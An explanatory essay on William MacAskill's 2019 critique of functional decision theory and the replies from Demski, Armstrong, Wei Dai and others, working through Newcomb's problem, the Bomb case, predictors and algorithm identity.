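# William MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory and the replies to it

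## The essay and the theory it attacks

On 13 September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the main discussion forum of the rationalist community. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an account of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. Many people in the rationalist community take the theory very seriously, but most academic decision theorists do not, and few of them had publicly explained why. MacAskill concluded that FDT has several deep problems that are fatal to it in its current form, and that there is little to be said in its favour.

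MacAskill wrote the essay informally, following the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion for a quick way to identify what the two camps disagree about. He apologised for a text "sloppier than I'd usually aim for in a philosophy paper", said he wasn't much of a decision theorist, and warned that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments. The essay criticises the 2017 paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory at length.

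### Three theories and four problems

Decision theorists ask which act a rational agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. On all the theories in this dispute, the agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would lead it to expect the best outcome if it learned it had chosen that act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. The three theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices. They differ when something in the world correlates with the act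 but isn't caused by it, and philosophers have devised a small set of problems with that feature.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. An agent following CDT takes both boxes, reasoning that the contents are now settled and that box A adds $1,000 either way. An agent following EDT takes only box B, because one-boxing is strong evidence that it holds the million. An agent following FDT also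 one-boxes, but reasons that the predictor has in effect worked through the agent's own decision procedure and reached the answer that the agent is about to reach.

In the transparent version, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both full, followers of CDT and EDT take both, since they can already see the million and their choice gives no further evidence about whether it is there. An agent following FDT still takes only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think this is the wrong answer.

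The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On CDT the agent should smoke, since smoking does no harm. On the standard form of EDT the agent should refrain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. With these payoffs, EDT favours refraining if smoking raises the agent's estimate of the chance of cancer by more than one in a thousand. This time FDT gives the same answer as CDT, because a lesion does not compute anybody's decision.

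In the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, named after Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, to be withdrawn there. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. On CDT and EDT, the hitchhiker has nothing left to gain by paying once in the city. A hitchhiker who foresees this cannot honestly promise the money, so the driver usually leaves. On FDT the hitchhiker pays, and so usually gets the lift.

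| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take box B only | Take box B only |
| Transparent version, both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take box B only |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |

Much of FDT's appeal is that it recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, since in each problem a background process outside the agent's control fixes the big prize and the agent decides only whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment about binding promises. An agent who follows CDT would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the predictor made her guess, but it would not bind itself to abstain from smoking,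 because that promise would do nothing for its health. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to decisions, and FDT is an attempt to explain that difference.

### One formula with three probabilities

MacAskill writes the theories so that they differ in a single symbol. Let A be an act, S a possible state of the world, and U(A, S) the utility that the agent gets from doing A in state S. The agent should pick the act with the highest total, summed over all the states:

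- EDT: Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)
- CDT: Σ P(S ∖ A) × U(A, S)
- FDT: Σ P(S † A) × U(A, S)

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given that the agent does A. P(S ∖ A) is a causal probability, which philosophers mostly read as how likely S would be if the agent were to do A and everything the act doesn't influence stayed the same. P(S † A) is how likely S would be if the algorithm the agent is running in this situation were to output A.

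In Newcomb's problem, the relevant state is whether box B is full. For EDT, the chance of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. For CDT, the chance is some number p whichever act the agent picks, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, because a different output from the agent's algorithm would have meant a different output from the predictor's model of it. In the smoking lesion, the † probabilities match the causal ones, so the chance of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes.

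The transparent version also depends on how FDT treats observations. A CDT agent who sees the million updates on that observation, and then chooses between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an FDT agent does not update in that way. What it sees only determines which question it asks, in this case what would happen if its algorithm, shown two full boxes, were to output "take one". The predictor worked out what the algorithm would output in that situation before she filled the box. The agent therefore treats the million as depending on its choice, even while looking at the money.

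FDT counts a correlation only if it reflects subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares define this as the relation that holds when two physical systems compute the same function. The behaviour of both systems then depends on that function, and both would behave differently if its output were different. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but both show 7336, and anyone who reads one display can infer the other. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a clerk who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Statistical correlation alone does not qualify. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the colour of the other.

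A function that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To compare its options, an agent following FDT therefore has to evaluate a logical counterfactual, asking what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on what. For the same reason, MacAskill warns when introducing the † symbol that its meaning may not be clear. He adds that, strictly, FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms and not acts, a distinction the formula leaves out.

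Defenders of FDT often argue from a related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a UDT agent as one that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might observe.

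In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, wrote that FDT was meant as "an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories" and that its vagueness was partly by design. Two years before the essay, MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the first paper on FDT, had already described the theory as a generalisation of UDT and an "umbrella category" with fewer philosophical commitments. A critic of the 2017 paper and a defender who reasons from UDT may therefore not be discussing quite the same theory, and a good reply on behalf of UDT does not necessarily defend everything in the paper.

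### From the first drafts to the renewed dispute

The theory's authors drafted the long paper first but released it second. They cut it down after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and material they cut became a separate paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", according to MIRI's announcement of the long paper. Soares wrote the separate paper with the philosopher Ben Levinstein and presented it in Seattle in May 2017. Its title comes from a puzzle in which Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow. CDT can recommend paying to flee to the other city, even though Death will have foreseen that too.

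The paper also contains a problem aimed at EDT, "XOR blackmail". A reliable predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house is free of termites and you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or your house has termites and you will not pay. Under EDT you should pay, because paying would be evidence that your house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT you should not, because your decision does not affect whether the house has termites.

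Yudkowsky and Soares sent the long paper to a philosophy journal, where the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz was one of the referees. Schwarz published much of the referee report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The report recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. According to Schwarz, the rejection had nothing to do with the authors being outsiders. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, overlooked close predecessors such as David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and gave arguments that did not support its main claims. Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong, but treated that as separate from whether a journal should publish the paper. One worry from the report also appears in MacAskill's essay. A probability function must assign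 probability 1 to logical facts and everything that follows from them, so a function obtained by supposing a mathematical falsehood may not be a probability function.

The shorter paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), fared better. *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version by late November 2019, about ten weeks after MacAskill's essay, and published it the following May. The phrase "fatal counterexamples" to CDT and EDT in the workshop abstract became "counterexamples" in the published one. Passing review at a leading journal shows that the referees found FDT worth discussing, but not that they believed it.

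In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) restated the case against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and recommended MacAskill's and Schwarz's pieces. The post at first named Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, but a correction then said that Levinstein does not hold the view.

The correction cites no source, and Levinstein's record is mixed. An undated University of Illinois profile, *Ben Levinstein*, calls him a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". A later paper, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), defends FDT against the charge that it manages the news as EDT does, but mentions FDT's "merits or demerits" without taking a side. This is consistent with the correction but does not confirm it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected to the head count, arguing that many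 accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, some of them in AI laboratories. The commenter claimed that a good share of these philosophers accept some form of FDT, without naming any of them.

MacAskill's essay raises five objections to FDT. He thought a great deal more work might answer the ones about predictors and algorithms, but that any version of FDT would still recommend guaranteed losses.

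- FDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows for certain to be worse than another, as in a case with a bomb in a box.
- Most ways of predicting a choice do not involve running the chooser's algorithm, so in most versions of Newcomb's problem FDT recommends taking both boxes, the answer its authors wanted to avoid.
- A tiny physical change in whatever process fills the box can reverse what FDT recommends.
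- No objective fact settles whether two physical processes, such as two calculators with different notation, are running the same algorithm, and so nothing settles what an agent following FDT should do.
- The claim that FDT gets agents the most utility is vague, and implausible once anyone makes it precise; Global CDT, on which acts and dispositions each get their own causal assessment, captures what is attractive in it.

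## Choosing a certain loss: the Bomb case

MacAskill's first objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain how much utility each act would produce, should choose the act that produces the most. MacAskill thinks such a choice doesn't require expected utility theory, and that any plausible decision theory should respect the principle. He then describes a case, Bomb, in which FDT violates it.

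You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but you have to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion (10^24) wrong. She left a note in which she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

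The last details remove the usual reasons for accepting a loss, such as protecting a reputation or keeping up a habit that will pay off later. On CDT and EDT you should take Right. On FDT you should take Left. If your algorithm were to output "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. His argument has three premises:

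1. In Bomb, FDT recommends taking Left.
2. The agent is certain that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100, which is far less bad.
3. A sound decision theory never recommends an act that the agent knows to be worse than another available act.

If all three are true, FDT is not a sound decision theory. MacAskill anticipates the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a very similar principle could cover near-certainty.

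### The price in advance and the price on the spot

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. Before the predictor makes her prediction, you can compare two policies. If your policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, she will almost always foresee this and leave the box empty, and you will lose nothing. Once in 10^24 times she will get it wrong and you will burn, so the policy has an expected cost of D/10^24. If your policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, you will almost always see one and pay $100, so the expected cost is about $100.

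| Policy on seeing a bomb | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once the bomb is in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D/10^24 | D |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

In advance, Left is the better policy whenever D is below 10^26. If you thought burning to death was as bad as losing a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left would cost you a trillionth of a dollar on average. Once you have seen the bomb, taking Left costs you the equivalent of a trillion dollars, while taking Right costs $100. Both calculations are correct, and the main dispute is over which one you should act on when you are standing in front of the boxes.

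### Judging by the prior

Demski argues that agents should choose by the calculation made in advance. The statement of Bomb includes an error rate, which only makes sense if things could have gone differently. Demski holds that a decision problem needs a well-specified way of getting agents into it, which Demski calls the "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they do across everything the construction might produce. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that takes Left will do better than an agent that takes Right. On this view, someone who objects that the agent burns is like a gambler who took a bet at those odds, lost, and then complained that the bet was irrational.

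With a perfect predictor, nobody could both see the bomb and take Left, so the case could not arise for an agent that follows FDT. Demski cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue about cases of that kind. MacAskill's case is possible only because the predictor has a one-in-10^24 chance of error, and Demski replies that an agent should then give that outcome a weight of only one in 10^24 when it chooses a strategy.

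MacAskill had seen this criterion in Demski's comments on a draft, and his essay answers it with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. MacAskill says that, judged by your prior, you should choose avocado, which is absurd. The example fails because a policy can depend on what you learn. Demski points out that "eat whichever you turn out to like" does better by the prior than "eat avocado whatever happens", so an updateless agent eats hummus too. Choosing the best policy in advance conflicts with ordinary updating only when something else, such as a prediction, depends on how you would respond to evidence you might never see.

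Demski also models the problem as a one-player game, a tree of chance events and decisions. FDT recommends the strategy, or set of choices for every decision point, with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. CDT's recommendation follows from adding subgame-optimality, the requirement that the strategy also be the best one from each later point onwards. On the branch where the bomb is in Left, taking Right is best from there, so the requirement rules out the strategy that does best overall. This analysis doesn't need logical counterfactuals. It shows a clear sense in which taking Left is optimal, which was Demski's main point, but it doesn't show that a rational agent should care about that sense once the bomb is in view.

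The gambling analogy is less convincing than the arithmetic. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus", offered a similar analogy in the comments under the essay: MacAskill is like someone who calls people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the agent in Bomb still has a decision to make, unlike the gambler and the passengers. The agent is more like a passenger who sees the engine on fire at the gate and boards anyway because flying is safe on average. A defender of FDT can reply that being willing to board a burning plane doesn't make planes safer, whereas Left is almost always empty precisely for agents who would take it with a bomb inside. That is true, but it describes how such agents usually fare, and this agent already knows that it is the exception.

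A writer who posts as Heighn defended the choice of Left along the same lines in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021). Heighn argues that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure leads to the best outcome, and that the answer is Left because agents who take Left virtually never meet the bomb. One commenter added that most readers assume the situation described is really happening, but people who know UDT don't take this for granted, because a UDT policy has to cover situations that may never arise, and the choice of policy helps determine which ones do. Another commenter asked what the thought experiment could be about if the situation in it isn't real. This exchange explains why the two sides misunderstand each other so much, but I don't think it helps FDT, because MacAskill is entitled to stipulate that the bomb is there and then ask what you should do.

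### Paying up after the fact

Guaranteed Payoffs also has consequences that many people dislike. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker violates it. An agent that follows the principle would keep the $1,000 once in the city, and so would rarely get the lift.

Vaniver's example is a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor stakes two dollars against one of yours. If you call the coin correctly, she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. If you call it wrongly, you can pay or back out, and the choice has no other effect on your life. Someone who would pay gains $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. Someone who would back out gains nothing. But once you have lost, you are certain that paying costs a dollar and backing out costs nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should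 back out. If you follow that principle, you can never profit from bets like this.

The coin bet is closer to Bomb than the hitchhiker case is. The hitchhiker who pays has already benefited, because being the sort of person who pays got them out of the desert. The loser of the coin bet pays for a benefit they would have received only if the coin had landed the other way. The agent who burns is in the same position but loses far more. So you could consistently think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent in Bomb should take Right, although you would need some principle other than Guaranteed Payoffs to explain the difference.

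One commenter suggested that an agent bound by the principle could not make credible promises. Another said that such an agent could not deter a nuclear attack, because retaliating gains nothing once the missiles have been launched. In a later thread, *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an alignment researcher likewise objected that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour.

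A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept all of this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz had already said that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because it guarantees you $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. On this view, you can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. The examples therefore count against the principle only for people who already think the hitchhiker or the loser of the bet would be right to pay.

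### What does the simulated agent see?

Armstrong also complained that Bomb is "a bit underdefined", because the predictor both predicts your choice and tells you her prediction. MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated version of you sees, and FDT's recommendation depends on that.

Wei Dai set out the two possibilities in a comment under the essay. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it will take Left, which is free and harmless, and the predictor will leave that box empty. If you nevertheless see a bomb, she has made her one-in-10^24 mistake. Your response to the bomb had no effect on her prediction, so you gain nothing by taking Left, and UDT recommends Right. MacAskill's first premise is false on this reading. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, as you do, then your response to the bomb is what the predictor predicted, and UDT recommends Left.

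The note creates a further problem. If it always reports the prediction truthfully, an agent could do the opposite of whatever it says, and the predictor would be wrong every time. A commenter on Heighn's second defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), worked through a version in which the agent might find no note, a note saying "Left" or a note saying "Right", which gives eight possible policies. If the agent's policy is to do the opposite of what the note says, truthful notes can appear no more than about once in 10^24 times without raising the predictor's error rate above what the problem allows. The commenter concluded that MacAskill had analysed a problem without a note and then applied the answer to a problem with one.

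A rewritten case from July 2026, called Bomb*, fixes these faults. Both boxes are transparent, so no note is needed. The predictor considers only what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left. She puts one there if she predicts you would take Right, and leaves the box empty if she predicts you would take Left. Even a contrary agent cannot make her unreliable, because she predicts its behaviour in only one situation. Taking Right now sets off a glitter bomb, which takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100. FDT recommends Left in Bomb*, provided that you would have accepted a 10^-24 chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. Armstrong's complaint about MacAskill's wording was fair, but MacAskill's objection to FDT still holds in Bomb*.

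### Perhaps you are the simulation

If the simulated agent sees exactly what the real agent sees, an agent can't tell which of the two it is. An agent disposed to take Left is simulated every time, but really faces a bomb only once in 10^24 times. Armstrong reasons that when such an agent sees a bomb, it is almost certainly the simulation, and should take Left so that the real agent finds an empty box. He therefore rejects the premise that the agent is certain it will burn.

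Heighn makes the same argument in 2025 with a thought experiment called Identical Rooms. You wake in a white room. Omega, the usual name for the predictor in these puzzles, has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two identical rooms to put you in, and has given you a pill that keeps you from remembering which. You may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take it, because the expected gain is $4,950. It would make no sense to ask what you should do given that the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did. According to Heighn, MacAskill makes this mistake when he writes that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that it will burn.

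Heighn's argument depends on how the predictor works. One commenter proposed that she might carefully analyse your brain instead of running a simulation. FDT would still recommend Left, but you would have no particular reason to think you were a simulation rather than the person in front of the bomb. One possible reply, raised in the comments on MacAskill's essay, is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. That is a large claim about minds to rest a decision theory on, and FDT doesn't need it, because its recommendation depends only on what the predictor computes, not on whether the computation is conscious.

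Dai raised a different difficulty and conceded that one version of MacAskill's argument "actually works". In this version, the agent cares only about itself and does not know whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is the real agent, taking Left will burn it. It therefore has reason to take Right. UDT cannot give that answer, because in UDT an agent's utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking who in them is "me". In effect, the theory forces the agent to be altruistic towards its copies.

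Someone replied that even this selfish agent would want to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes. Dai agreed, but was not sure how to respond if the agent answered that it had not in fact bound itself. Dai thinks the problem matters for humans, who plausibly have self-centred values of this kind, but matters less for AI, because it doesn't seem to make sense to build a system with such values.

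Dai still listed this as an open problem in a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Self-centred values are not reflectively consistent (an agent who has them would want to change them), but humans seem to have them anyway. One commenter answered that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that not doing so is irrational, much like making plans that your later self will predictably abandon. Even if that is right, when the predictor analyses your brain without making a copy of you, there is nobody else to be altruistic towards, and the case for Left again depends on judging by the prior.

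### A very small chance of a very bad death

Another commenter under MacAskill's essay suspected that Bomb is persuasive because of a familiar bias. Most people would not press a button that gives them $100 but has a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, although they take far greater risks for less money all the time. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less reliable. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a policy of taking Left would cost $10 on average and one of taking Right would cost $99.

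This is a good reason to distrust our reactions to the policy of taking Left, but the agent in Bomb has already seen the bomb, so the risk it faces is not tiny. In the milder version, an agent that has seen the fine and still takes Left knowingly loses $900 more than it had to. That loss is easier to accept, but choosing it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

The case also depends on trusting its extreme numbers. Anyone who found a bomb in the box should suspect that they had been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose there is some chance that the bomb would be there whatever you were going to do, and that you would count burning to death as equal to losing a billion dollars. If that chance is more than one in ten million, the policy of taking Left has a higher expected cost in advance than the $100 fee for Right, so FDT recommends Right. A commenter on Heighn's 2025 post argued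 more generally that even a tiny uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. FDT would therefore hardly ever recommend taking the bomb in real life, but MacAskill objects to what it recommends when the numbers are beyond doubt.

### Bomb as a game

In July 2026 a defender of FDT argued that cases like Bomb belong to game theory. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what you will actually do and doesn't let you see the forecast. In Bomb, if the note is informative, the predictor has to work out what you would do in a situation that may never arise, and then decide whether to bring it about. Players in other games do this all the time. Someone proposing how to split a sum of money makes a fair offer because they expect the other person to reject a greedy one, even if they never make the greedy offer.

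The argument recasts Bomb as a ransomware case. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data (planting the bomb). The company can then pay $100 to get the data back (taking Right) or refuse and suffer a large loss (taking Left). The extortionist also loses if the company refuses, so she first predicts what it would do and attacks only if she expects it to pay. She therefore attacks companies that follow CDT, which would pay, and almost always leaves alone companies that follow FDT, which would refuse. Once in 10^24 times she misjudges an FDT company and attacks it. The company then takes the large loss, but its policy of refusing protects it the rest of the time.

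Refusing to pay extortionists seems much more reasonable than walking into a fire, partly because the extortion story adds one thing, a motive. The extortionist attacks for profit, and a policy of refusal removes that profit, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no motive. But the motive doesn't change the agent's payoffs, so anyone who thinks the company should refuse to pay even after the attack has to explain why the extortionist's motive should matter to a company that is choosing only for its own benefit.

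Game theory does not settle which calculation should govern the act either. In 2017 a correspondent of MIRI guessed that FDT might be a way to clarify ambiguous games with strong predictors, and that game theorists would get the right answers once the problems were properly specified. But many game theorists require a strategy to be optimal at every point in the game, a requirement Demski wants to drop, and they reject threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. According to the July argument, the disagreement is one of the oldest in game theory, over whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the person who made it, and the word "rational" cannot settle it.

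## When a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm

In Bomb, MacAskill stipulates that the predictor runs a simulation of you. Most predictors don't simulate the person whose choice they are predicting. People predict each other's choices from habits, tastes and background, and in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* MacAskill also asks what FDT recommends when a prediction rests on that kind of evidence.

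### Predicting from nationality

MacAskill argues that a predictor can predict your choice without running anything like your algorithm. She might go only by whether you are Scottish or English, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how you have chosen in the past, or paint the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle not to pick it up. In these cases, he argues, FDT would treat the link between your choice and her prediction as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing if she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so almost any method that is more accurate than chance creates a Newcomb problem. In the vast majority of these problems, FDT would give the same recommendation as CDT, even though the intuition that one should one-box was what motivated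 FDT.

Armstrong replied that two-boxing is obviously right when nationality determines what is in the box. An English agent will find box B empty and a Scottish agent will find it full, so either gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Another commenter pointed out that EDT agrees. If you know that you are English and that the predictor uses only nationality, your chance of getting the million is zero whichever choice you make, and you learn nothing new from your choice. CDT, EDT and FDT therefore all recommend two-boxing, so MacAskill's example, as he describes it, is not an objection to FDT in particular.

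The example is easy to repair. Suppose you know that the predictor bases its prediction on an inborn trait, but not which one, and that 90 per cent of one-boxers have the trait but only 10 per cent of two-boxers do. One-boxing is then good evidence that you have the trait, so under EDT it has an expected value of $900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing. FDT still recommends two-boxing, because your inborn traits would be the same if your algorithm had a different output.

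This version does separate the theories, but it has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with money in place of health. Anyone who accepts FDT's advice to smoke should accept its advice here too. MacAskill's remaining objection is that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. Vaniver thinks it always did, because you should one-box if she uses features you can control and two-box otherwise. In Vaniver's view, a simulation is just a realistic way to give you that control. People who one-box simply because one-boxers usually leave rich have the same reason to one-box in the inborn-trait case. Under FDT that reason doesn't count, so EDT suits them better.

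The case is different when the predictor knows your past choices. In a later defence of FDT on LessWrong, she has watched you play 100 earlier games and fills the box if you one-boxed in more than half of them. She isn't running your algorithm, but your earlier selves were, so her prediction depends on it and FDT recommends one-boxing. An agent that knew her method could average almost $1,000,500 a game by one-boxing slightly more than half the time and two-boxing otherwise. This reasoning applies only if the same decision procedure governs all the games, because if you have since changed how you decide, your record is just another fact about you that you can't alter.

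Demski tried to find some dependence in the nationality case too. Perhaps 10 per cent of Scots, including you, read a certain fairy tale as children, and it is part of why you two-box. If you one-boxed, those Scots might too, though a 10 per cent shift may not be enough to change the prediction. Demski also suggested that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT, and that FDT's creators would happily two-box in those.

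Even so, Demski was "basically sympathetic" to the objection and conceded that FDT agents two-box "more than we would like". For example, some formal versions of these theories go wrong when the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Demski treats avoiding such failures as a requirement for a better account of logical counterfactuals. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means nobody can yet say exactly which predictors an FDT agent would one-box against.

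### A small change that reverses the advice

MacAskill's next objection is that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. In his example, a physical process S, such as a lesion, tends to cause both one-boxing and a full box. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. But if S fills the box through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make you one-box, and puts the money in, MacAskill assumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing. He finds it arbitrary that adding this agent should change the recommendation.

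Vaniver rejected that assumption, arguing that in the simplest description of the case, S still comes before your decision and doesn't depend on it, so the go-between changes nothing and FDT still recommends two-boxing. This seems right, because someone who reads your lesion is in the same position as someone who reads your passport.

MacAskill has another version without a go-between. In it, S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor working through your decision. At some point in the series, FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

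Several commenters answered that any theory that tells you to pick the best option will have jumps like this. Vaniver's example is a choice between two hotels. If the price of the dearer one creeps down, at some point you suddenly switch to it. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if you are unsure how the predictor works. Let p be the probability that her prediction depends on your algorithm, and assume that she is always right if it does. If it doesn't, the contents of the box are the same whatever you choose. One-boxing gives you an extra $1,000,000 with probability p and costs you $1,000 for certain, so it is better when

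p × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or p > 0.001.

At p = 0.0009 two-boxing is better by $100, and at p = 0.0011 one-boxing is better by $100. The recommendation changes at p = 0.001, where the two choices are equally good. So FDT recommends one-boxing more often than the nationality example suggests. If you know that a predictor has an excellent record but have no idea how she does it, FDT recommends one-boxing as long as you think there is more than one chance in a thousand that her method depends on your algorithm.

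However, this answers only part of MacAskill's worry. In his series of cases, you could know every physical detail of S, so that p no longer measures your ignorance, and somewhere in the middle there may still be no fact about whether S computes your decision. A defender could say that dependence comes in degrees, as it does in Demski's fairy tale. The degree would then rise smoothly along the series, and the advice would change where the expected gain passed $1,000, as it does with hotel prices. But FDT has no measure of degrees of dependence.

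Demski objected that CDT has the same problem, since a small physical change can also alter what causes what. That is true, but the problem is easier for CDT to solve, because an experimenter can change one thing and measure how much another changes in response, whereas nobody can change the output of a mathematical function.

### When are two algorithms the same?

MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running, though the arguments so far have assumed one. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. For 2 + 2, ours shows 4 and the foreign one shows –4. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, which is a different algorithm. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators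 run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to interpret it. Whether a simulation of you runs the same algorithm as you would also depend on interpretation, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

MacAskill adds that most accounts of computation allow a single physical process to run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match your decision algorithm, then imagining a different output from your algorithm would also mean imagining a different economy. You would have to weigh the resulting economic gains or losses when deciding whether to take the second box.

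Armstrong replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning you can turn one into the other by relabelling. In the same way, your simulation might output "deux boîtes" where you output "two-box". The simulation also differs from you in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of these differences affects what goes into the box.

This is a good answer to the calculator example. It implies that a machine that always does the opposite of what you do is also the same as you up to relabelling. That might seem too generous, but it is compatible with FDT, which only requires that the machine's output would be different if yours were. You also don't have to decide what the machine's symbols mean, because all that matters is which symbol leads the predictor to put money in the box, and that is an ordinary physical fact.

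Relabelling doesn't help with the economy, though, because the more freely we can relabel things, the more things will match your algorithm by accident. To solve that problem, FDT needs some account of when a physical system really carries out a computation.

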